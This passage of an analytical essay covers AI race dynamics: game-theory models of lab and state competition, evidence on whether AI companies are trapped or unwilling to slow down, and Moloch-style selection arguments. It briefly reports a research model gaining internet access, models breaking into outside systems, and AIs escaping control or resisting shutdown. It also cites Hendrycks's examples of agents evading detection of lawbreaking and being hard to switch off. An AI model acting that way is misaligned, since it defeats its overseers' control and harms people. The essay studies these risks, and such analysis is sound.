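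Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models both causes of harm together. In the model, three labs go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all move at the speed that is best for them as a group, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. The difference of 69 percentage points is a coordination failure. The labs would accept the remaining 6 per cent even with perfect coordination, and Gan's calculation of what is best for them leaves out everyone else's losses.

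These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the value of a head start so that the labs would race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that real labs are racing or that a catastrophe is likely.

The model is useful for separating two reasons to race. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the market, and each of the three labs counts only the harm it would suffer itself, which is a third of the danger it creates for the group. In the model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent if speed no longer helped a lab win the market, and to 33 per cent if each lab counted the danger to all three. Either change would slow the labs a great deal, because each reason to race strengthens the other.

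### Hidden progress

Because a firm can respond only to what it sees, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model internally and releasing it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival finds out. With a *g* of 0.5, two years of secret racing gives it a lead of 1, equal to a year's worth of racing. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap, so the firm that cheated earns more until a disaster occurs.

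In the example with a discount rate of 0.2, pacing survives a lag of up to 4 years if the hazard is 0.1, but only up to about 8 months if the hazard is 0.06. Developers are more tempted to cheat at the lower hazard because the race that follows is less dangerous to them. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is above 0.15, but not even a very short one if it is below 0.05.

This result can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safer when they know less. Teams in their model learn how capable a rival is and then make a single decision, so learning that a rival is close can only make them more willing to take risks. The two firms here learn how fast a rival is going and can respond. A developer that announced a breakthrough might therefore make the race more dangerous, while one that proved it had slowed down might make it safer.

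A race can also continue because each firm doubts that its rival will ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can't restart once they stop, and that suspect each other of being a type that never stops. If the danger is high enough that each firm would stop if the other did, the outcome depends on trust. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

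Faster detection doesn't always help in this model. At a moderate level of trust, it can make each firm prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither is willing to stop first. A firm that stops knows that its rival will follow soon enough only when detection is faster still.

### Four situations for two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide once whether to race to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field) or to pause. A state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and its system carries no risk.

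The 15 per cent figure is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of AI researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Median forecasts for human extinction are often around 5 per cent.

The model produces four situations:

| Situation | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
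| Subversion | The leading state pauses and the lagging state races |
| Preemption | Both states race |

The harm from losing control, *C*, has the largest effect on which situation the states are in. A safe victory is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. If two evenly matched states are in such a winner-take-all contest and the more capable one is fairly sure to win, the model puts them in Preemption when *C* is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is higher. So if both governments think losing control would be five times as bad as victory would be good, they are in Trust, which is a stag hunt.

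When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the laggard prefers to race. Suppose *C* is 2 and the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races despite the risk, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent.

A smaller prize for winning makes it easier to pause. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, evenly matched states move from Preemption to Trust at a *C* of 0.8. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing easier, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning. A race is harder to stop when it is less dangerous, and if the chance of losing control is 5 per cent instead of 15, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

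Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since late 2023, beginning with Britain. This evidence is weak because a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still give more weight to falling behind. The model also favours pausing by assuming that a pause removes all the danger and that someone still wins the prize later. If a paused project remained somewhat dangerous, or the loser went on to build its own system, pausing would achieve less.

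### When shared ruin deters nobody

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a big enough disaster stops the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion using real options theory, a method for valuing the chance to delay an investment. Normally, the more an investor could lose by acting too soon, the more reason they have to wait. Tan argues that this does not hold when everyone suffers the loss, whoever causes it.

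Suppose a powerful AI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first, and nothing to anyone else. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the system does what its owner wants, and otherwise a disaster costs each side *D*. Deploying first is therefore worth

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and coming second is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*. The disaster term appears in both, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Each side wants to be first whenever *πV* is larger than *I*, however large *D* is.

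For example, if *π* is 0.8, *I* is 1 and *D* is 50, each side will deploy once *V* passes 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above 13.75. Tan calls the range between those values the suicide region, where each side rushes to deploy at an expected loss. If *D* is 500, the region extends to 126, while the deployment threshold stays at 1.25.

The result depends on at least one side always deploying. If one developer waits, its rival is certain to deploy, at the same risk. If there were instead a one in ten chance that the rival would also hold back permanently, waiting might prevent the disaster, and *D* would no longer cancel out. With a *D* of 50, a developer would then deploy only if *V* were above 2.5, and with a *D* of 500, only if *V* were above 13.75.

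Tan defends the assumption by saying the model covers a race already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon had earlier modeled the choice before a race begins, and found that restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. But developers may still be able to stop once a race is under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down at any point, and each does so because the other will respond.

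Tan's model is more convincing about developers who believe they are safer than their rivals. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. By its own estimate, deploying first reduces expected losses by a tenth of *D*, so the worse the possible disaster, the more eager it is to deploy first. If each developer thinks it is the safer one, concern about the danger speeds up the race.

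### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous even for the winner. They grant for the sake of argument that the first state to build it will be able to dominate all the others, as advocates of racing often assume, and that states care most about their own survival.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race between two states to build an AI system that could defeat any army is a stag hunt, because each state would rather hold back if it knew the other would. A rival that expected to be dominated would have good reason to attack a state's project before it was finished. The system would also be fatal to its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own government.

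They accept that a state may still race out of fear. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and that China is 20 per cent likely to build it if the United States holds back. Being at China's mercy would be as bad as the disaster, so the United States builds superintelligence. It would hold back if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10 per cent.

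Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches the best humans at every cognitive task) could dominate its rivals. It might need a large lead to do so, and a large lead is hard to keep. Rivals can train their own models on the leader's outputs, steal its model or sabotage its data centres. An AI that rapidly improved itself could produce a larger lead, but it would also be more likely to escape its owner's control.

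These arguments change the payoffs. The table shows what one side gets in each case, and how likely the other side must be to hold back before holding back is the better choice:

| | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100%, and then only a tie |
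| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant choice with their payoffs. This is true only of strict dominance. Racing does just as well as holding back if the other state holds back, and better if it races, so a cautious state would still race. The rest of their case has to rely on claims that are not in the payoff table. They argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, and that human extinction could be much worse than losing to a rival.

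Katzke and Futerman's payoffs make it look easy for states to trust each other, but the numbers were chosen only to illustrate the order of preference. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 2, the game would still be a stag hunt, but each state would need to be 50 per cent sure that the other would cooperate. Calling the race a stag hunt therefore does not settle whether cooperation is achievable.

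The two papers' arguments are also in tension. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would be decisive. If they are right, the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe are smaller, because a rival has less reason to start a war to prevent a win, and losing control of the system may be survivable. Someone who accepts both papers has to decide how much a smaller prize weakens the case for racing and how much it weakens the case against it.

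Whether a race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma also depends on what each side wants. Suppose safe domination is worth 1 to a state, defeat is worth 0, and racing alone carries a 10 per cent risk of a disaster worth −*C*. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 − 0.1*C*. A state that mostly wants security might value mutual restraint at 0.9, and would then prefer restraint however mild the disaster. A state that values restraint at only 0.5, because it wants to dominate, would prefer to race alone unless the disaster were more than four times as bad as domination was good. The first state could therefore be in a stag hunt and the second in a prisoner's dilemma, even with the same technology and risk.

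## Are AI companies trapped or unwilling to slow down?

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all said publicly that AI development should slow down, but their companies kept competing to build more capable systems. Competition may leave them no choice, or they may be able to slow down but prefer to win. Their behavior doesn't show which explanation is right, because companies would race both if they were stuck in a stag hunt and if they preferred racing.

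### The argument that they are trapped

The case for a trap rests on four claims:

1. The companies' leaders would prefer every company to go slower.
2. A company that slows down alone loses its place among the leaders.
3. Its absence would not make the world safer, because less careful rivals would carry on.
4. No binding agreement to slow down together is available.

If all four are true, even leaders with reasonable values will race, and replacing one of them with a kinder person would change little. Anthropic reasoned this way in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research.

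In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough for both to slow down, they are in a stag hunt instead.

**Do the leaders want everyone to slow down?** They say they do, but their saying so is weak evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did delay his company's stock market listing, citing safety work. A leader can also sincerely want a slower race and still want to win it. Leaders' claims to want a slowdown are most believable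 if they mean a modest one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he is not someone who wants to stop but can't.

A company that slowed down would lose some ground to its rivals, but how much depends on how long it slowed down. Katja Grace, a researcher who founded the group AI Impacts, thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat any pressure as if it were unlimited. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could spend up to three months on safety without falling behind its closest rival. A company without a lead would fall behind, and the gap might widen if its rivals used their better models to speed up their research.

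Anthropic's answer to whether the world would be safer without it is awkward for its strategy, which Amodei calls a Race to the Top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic (2026) also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. But if rivals copy Anthropic's precautions, they may also copy its speed, and Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field".

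In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best safety practices are still far from adequate. Anthropic could reply that rivals copy measures that require little sacrifice. A company gives up little by adding a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, but it could lose the lead by delaying for several months. Anthropic's rivals might therefore adopt the filter and ignore the delay.

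Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what would stop Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind from agreeing to pause. All four say AI is dangerous, and they are rich, powerful and very capable. The usual answers are competition law, the difficulty of checking compliance, and China. These are real obstacles, but people who run four of the world's most ambitious companies have overcome harder ones when they wanted to. If nobody has seriously tried to remove these obstacles, they are weak evidence that the companies are trapped.

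### Grace's case against taking the race for granted

The four claims assume that powerful AI is worth building first if others are going to build it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) questions this with three simple games. In each game, two players have ten units of wealth and can either spend one unit to build or hold back.

In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In the second game, everyone is ruined if anyone builds. In the third, there is an even chance of ruin, and otherwise the arms race goes ahead as usual. One player's average payoffs are:

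| | Neither builds | Builds alone | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| Certain ruin | 0 | −11 | −11 | −10 |
| Even chance of ruin | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, but the game changes with the chance of ruin. If ruin is certain, nobody should build, even if a rival will. If the odds of ruin are even, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by doing whatever the other does.

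With these payoffs, building alone is worth 9 − 20*q*, where *q* is the chance of ruin, so it beats mutual restraint only if *q* is below 45 per cent. If the rival is building anyway, a player should build too unless *q* is above 90 per cent. Few AI developers put the risk anywhere near 45 per cent, so under these payoffs they may be in an arms race. But in this game, ruin is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If ruin is more than eight times as bad as that, a 10 per cent risk is enough to turn the arms race into a stag hunt.

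Grace's argument therefore doesn't show that racing is irrational for a developer that expects its rival to build. Australia's Lowy Institute expects states to race even when catastrophe is likely, because certain defeat looks worse to them. But Grace undermines the claim that racing is the best choice whatever others do, so a developer in this position should look hard for ways to reassure its rivals.

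Racing can be a mistake even when a rival won't stop. In one of Grace's more detailed models, the rival puts all its effort into making its AI more capable. An unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and half of each developer's safety work benefits the other. The first developer does best to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, since that takes the rival halfway to full safety. Some of Grace's friends reply that a rival might ignore the safety research or use its victory badly. Grace accepts that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

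Grace also points out that countries already avoid some valuable technologies. Human cloning and the genetic modification of babies could in theory give a country an advantage, but hardly anyone pursues them, and countries came to avoid them without an explicit agreement. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because no company was earning billions from cloning when governments turned against it.

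### How to tell the difference

Companies might also race because their leaders think the danger is small. They would be neither trapped nor indifferent to the victims, though they might be wrong. Each of the three explanations leads to different predictions:

| | When rivals might slow down too | When outsiders ask to check | When evidence of danger appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped | Makes conditional offers | Accepts checks, especially if rivals do | Seeks an agreement, but hesitates to slow down alone |
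| Unwilling | Praises restraint and avoids being bound | Limits what outsiders can see or publish | Carries on unless somebody forces it to stop |
| Thinks the risk is small | Sees little need for an agreement | Has no strong reason to refuse | Slows down, alone if necessary |

An event helps show whether AI companies are trapped or unwilling to slow down only if it was more likely under one explanation than the other. Most public statements about AI were not. A company can also be partly trapped and partly unwilling, and companies may differ from one another.

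### A promise withdrawn, and a petition

In 2023, Anthropic's first scaling policy committed the company to pause if it could not make its models safe enough before they reached the next level of capability. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes, the company replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 and justified the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem. It kept a list of safeguards that it thought the whole industry should adopt, but no longer promised to implement them alone.

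Anthropic's announcement gave other reasons too. Tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, so a model could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge without anyone knowing whether it would help a terrorist. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards were also more than any one company could achieve alone, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, which researchers at RAND considered "currently not possible". That last reason would apply even to a company with no competitors.

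The new policy included two conditional promises to delay. Anthropic would delay if it had built or was about to build a "highly capable" model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. That delay would last until it could make a strong case that the model was safe, or until its lead was gone. Anthropic would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make a strong case for that model's safety, and this delay would last until it matched their safety.

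A company trapped by competition should offer conditional promises to slow down, so Anthropic's promises count in its favour. But they don't cover the most likely situation, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions are met, and admits that it often won't have enough information to know.

It is harder to interpret why Anthropic gave up its original promise. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so competition had not yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. A company unwilling to slow down would drop a burdensome promise shortly before having to keep it, but a trapped company that foresaw the same choice might do so too, if it preferred to admit the problem early.

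By the summer the companies were talking about slowing down, but they talked about it differently. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI said that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should make the rules.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, which means limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves so that safety work can keep up. It did not ask any company to slow down. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

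Signing required very little of the employees, and people at all three kinds of company might have done it. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports critics' complaints that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a better reason for signing. He wanted to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. In a stag hunt, common knowledge can help each side expect the other to cooperate. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved, which is a more demanding request than the statement's.

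### September: agreement without a deal

On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but the other two steps required other companies and governments to act.

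Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He attributed the faster progress mainly to AI helping to build its successors. He thought a 2023 proposal to pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then.

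Someone who had thought the immediate risk was small would behave this way. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal, and a leader has less to lose than a challenger if everyone slows down. Karpf also argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already tested and audited its models in ways that Amodei wanted the law to require of others.

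*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. A company unwilling to slow down could also have endorsed it, particularly with members of Congress demanding new laws and an election seven weeks away.

That night David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

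The dare is a better test of the four companies together than of any one company, which would fail it whether it was trapped or unwilling. Each leader had just heard the other three say they wanted the same thing, so if the companies were in a stag hunt, the hardest part, trusting the others to cooperate, should have become easier. Altman also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That doesn't mean the four could legally have agreed on a common speed, but it does mean they could have done more than talk.

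The companies' other reason for not going further is China. Amodei wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects will pull ahead. Even if he is right, this limits how long American companies can slow down but doesn't explain why they would fail to use the time they have. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that serious regulation within the United States might come before an international deal.

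### OpenAI stops work twice

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work by then. According to Axios, on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it later stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

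These pauses are some of the year's best evidence on whether AI companies are trapped or unwilling to slow down. OpenAI stopped alone, without a promise from any rival, which a completely trapped company could not have done. It stopped because something had gone wrong, which is what a company that had underestimated the risk would do.

But the pauses were also short, and OpenAI used them to deal with particular failures. A manufacturer that is unwilling to slow down will still stop a production line that is injuring people, then run it as fast as before. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI responded to an actual failure after dismissing a warning of one.

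OpenAI's decision not to go public that year is similarly mixed evidence. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Postponing the listing spared OpenAI some pressure from the stock market but did not necessarily mean slowing down.

### The White House accord

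On 29 September, OpenAI's president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of safety checks: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results.

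None of these checks limits how fast a company develops AI. The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies promised to meet regularly and set common standards, which could eventually lead to something stricter. But Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

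Any of the three kinds of company would have signed the accord, so it is better evidence of whether a binding agreement was available than of which kind of company signed it. A government can enforce a limit that competitors can't enforce on one another, but Trump told the companies to police themselves. That supports the companies' claim that nobody was offering them a way to bind each other. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks, who had dared the companies to act, treated it as proof that they were now taking responsibility.

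### What the evaluators could see

Outside evaluators provide a better test, because a company that lets them in risks having them find something embarrassing or confirm that it isn't slowing down. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators in the autumn. Altman had called the idea great, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR.

Both companies did more than praise the idea, but Karpf doubts that it will work without a law behind it. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Evaluators who earn far less than the staff around them may apply for jobs at the company they are checking. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

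METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early result of this kind of access. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

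The estimate shows that Anthropic had not yet slowed its AI development when its chief executive was calling for restraint. It doesn't show that he went back on his word, because much of the acceleration came before September. It also doesn't reveal a motive, since trapped and unwilling companies would both have been going as fast as they could.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the whole field to slow down. METR was free to disclose the removal.

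Another restriction is harder to defend on those grounds. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Anthropic didn't let METR assess how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A rival could learn something from that figure if METR published it, but METR could have examined it in confidence. It is also one of the figures competitors would most want an outsider to check before believing that Anthropic was slowing down. The refusal is therefore more consistent with Anthropic being unwilling to slow down than with it being trapped.

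METR's estimate is also relevant to the promises Anthropic made in February. The policy defined a highly capable model partly as one that could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's figures show that Anthropic has already met it.

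Under the February wording, Anthropic would have to delay after crossing the threshold only if it was clearly ahead or if its competitors were all demonstrably safe. With rivals level or a few months behind, and no agreed way to judge their safety, neither condition is likely to hold, so Anthropic could keep every promise in the policy without ever slowing down.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

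The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Nate Soares, who heads an institute that has warned about superintelligence for decades. Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, also signed. People with such different views probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Some signatories run AI companies themselves.

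Much of the statement's account of Anthropic's conduct is true. The company warned about self-improving AI, was racing, and had weakened its pledge to pause. But a trapped company would have done the same, so these facts can't show that Anthropic was unwilling to stop. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger. A company that says it is trapped should be careful about presenting itself to customers and investors as the safe choice, because by its own account competition prevents it from being as safe as it would like.

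The statement singles out Anthropic for its claims about safety, although the introduction says Anthropic's rivals are racing too. Anthropic had made more promises than they had, which gave critics more to hold against it. Punishing only the company that makes promises could discourage others from making any. But if nobody objects when a company withdraws a promise, its next one will be less credible, and a trapped company needs others to believe its promises.

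### A delay and a waiting period

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.) Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

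The company also said it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making its successors more capable. Amodei called for a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters.

Anthropic's own wait is therefore between 16 and 23 per cent as long as the one it says everyone should observe. A trapped company would show such a gap, because it would fall behind its competitors unless they waited too. But an unwilling company might also ask for a strict law if it expected the law not to pass, and the Trump administration had shown no interest in one. Karpf's complaint that Anthropic wants to impose its existing habits on others applies less well here, because a 60-day wait would be more than four times as long as its own.

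The six-week delay is stronger evidence than the waiting period. Anthropic took it without an incident, a law or a promise from a competitor, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in such a close race. But better security also protects a valuable product from thieves, so the delay may have partly served the company's commercial interest. Anthropic could also keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

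Even a complete six-week stop would have had a limited effect. A company that works at twice its previous pace but loses six weeks in a year still makes about 1.8 times as much progress as before. If the true speed-up is only 1.3 times, at the low end of METR's range, the stop would cancel about half of the gain.

Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, whereas Martin notes that AI stocks had fallen in the week after Amodei's first essay. Share prices move for many reasons, so this rise doesn't prove that a company loses nothing by holding back. Still, together with OpenAI's pauses, the delay shows that a leading company can slow down alone for a few weeks and remain competitive. No leading company has tried a slowdown lasting several months.

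A more demanding promise would better distinguish a trapped company from an unwilling one. Anthropic could promise, for example, to wait 60 days after training each new frontier model if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI did the same, and let evaluators publish whether it had waited. A trapped company would lose little by offering this, because it would have to wait only if the others did, while an unwilling company would risk the others accepting and having to wait too. Anthropic's February promises are conditional in the same way, but they don't name the competitors or the length of the delay, and Anthropic decides whether the conditions have been met.

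## How competition changes values, and values change competition

An AI company may start out willing to slow down if its rivals do, but lose that willingness after years of racing because it has hired, promoted and raised money from people who want to win. Its determination to win then makes its rivals race harder. If competition and bad values reinforce each other in this way, it may seem pointless to ask which one caused a harm.

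### The argument from Moloch

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) is the best-known argument that competition destroys values. In one of its examples, a few rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short and some of each generation starve. Then one group gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of its young die. Eventually no rat makes art, even though none of them opposed it.

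Even a small reproductive advantage is enough for the group without art to take over. Suppose one rat in a hundred belongs to that group, and its members leave 5 per cent more surviving offspring than the others. That group will make up half the population after 94 generations and 99 per cent after 188.

The general argument is that agents competing for something, such as food, customers or votes, can sometimes get ahead by giving up something else they value. Those who do so prosper, and the rest must follow or disappear. Once all the survivors have given it up, none of them is ahead any more, and the thing they valued is gone. The same then happens to the next value that someone can trade for an advantage.

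Alexander applies this to a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more but would lose customers to cheaper rivals if he did. He may cut wages reluctantly, without changing his values. He may go bankrupt and leave the industry to owners who never minded low wages. Or he may cut wages and come to believe that his workers deserve no more. If a minimum wage later ends the competition over pay, the reluctant owner will welcome it, but the others may lobby for its repeal.

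This is also a problem for the reply in Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* that people need to be only slightly unselfish to escape such traps. The reply assumes their unselfishness will last, but if unselfish owners keep going out of business, there may soon be too few of them to build the institutions that would have helped.

Alexander doesn't think competition always goes this far. Spare resources and physical limits slow it down, and laws and customs can stop it. Competitors also often have to please people to win. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to make coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. But if the owners find a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill without their knowing why, competition will favour using it. If a robot can pick the coffee, the owners no longer need to please the workers.

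He fears that technology will weaken these restraints one by one, and hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition. That would solve the coordination problem by making everything depend on one agent's values, which no rival could correct if they were bad.

### What selection needs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a similar argument about AI systems. Natural selection can occur without genes. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it requires variation between individuals, some inheritance from one generation to the next, and differences in how successfully the variants spread. AI systems seem to meet these conditions, because companies adapt them for different purposes, developers build new systems from old ones, and customers buy more of those that work best.

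Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish because it helps the system spread at other people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything.

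Selection is weak if any of Lewontin's conditions is weak. Alexander's example is the Quiverfull movement, Christians who aim to have very large families. Supporters calculated that if they were 2 per cent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be about half the population within three generations. But according to one of their own articles, 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, a couple with eight children would produce only 1.6 adult followers, and the movement would shrink.

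Hendrycks argues that selection among AI systems would be weak only if they adapted slowly, were few in number, or faced little competition, and he expects none of these. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection without becoming selfish. AI companies borrow features from one another, so a useful feature can outlive the system it came from. Engineers also make large, deliberate changes, whereas evolution mostly works through small, random ones.

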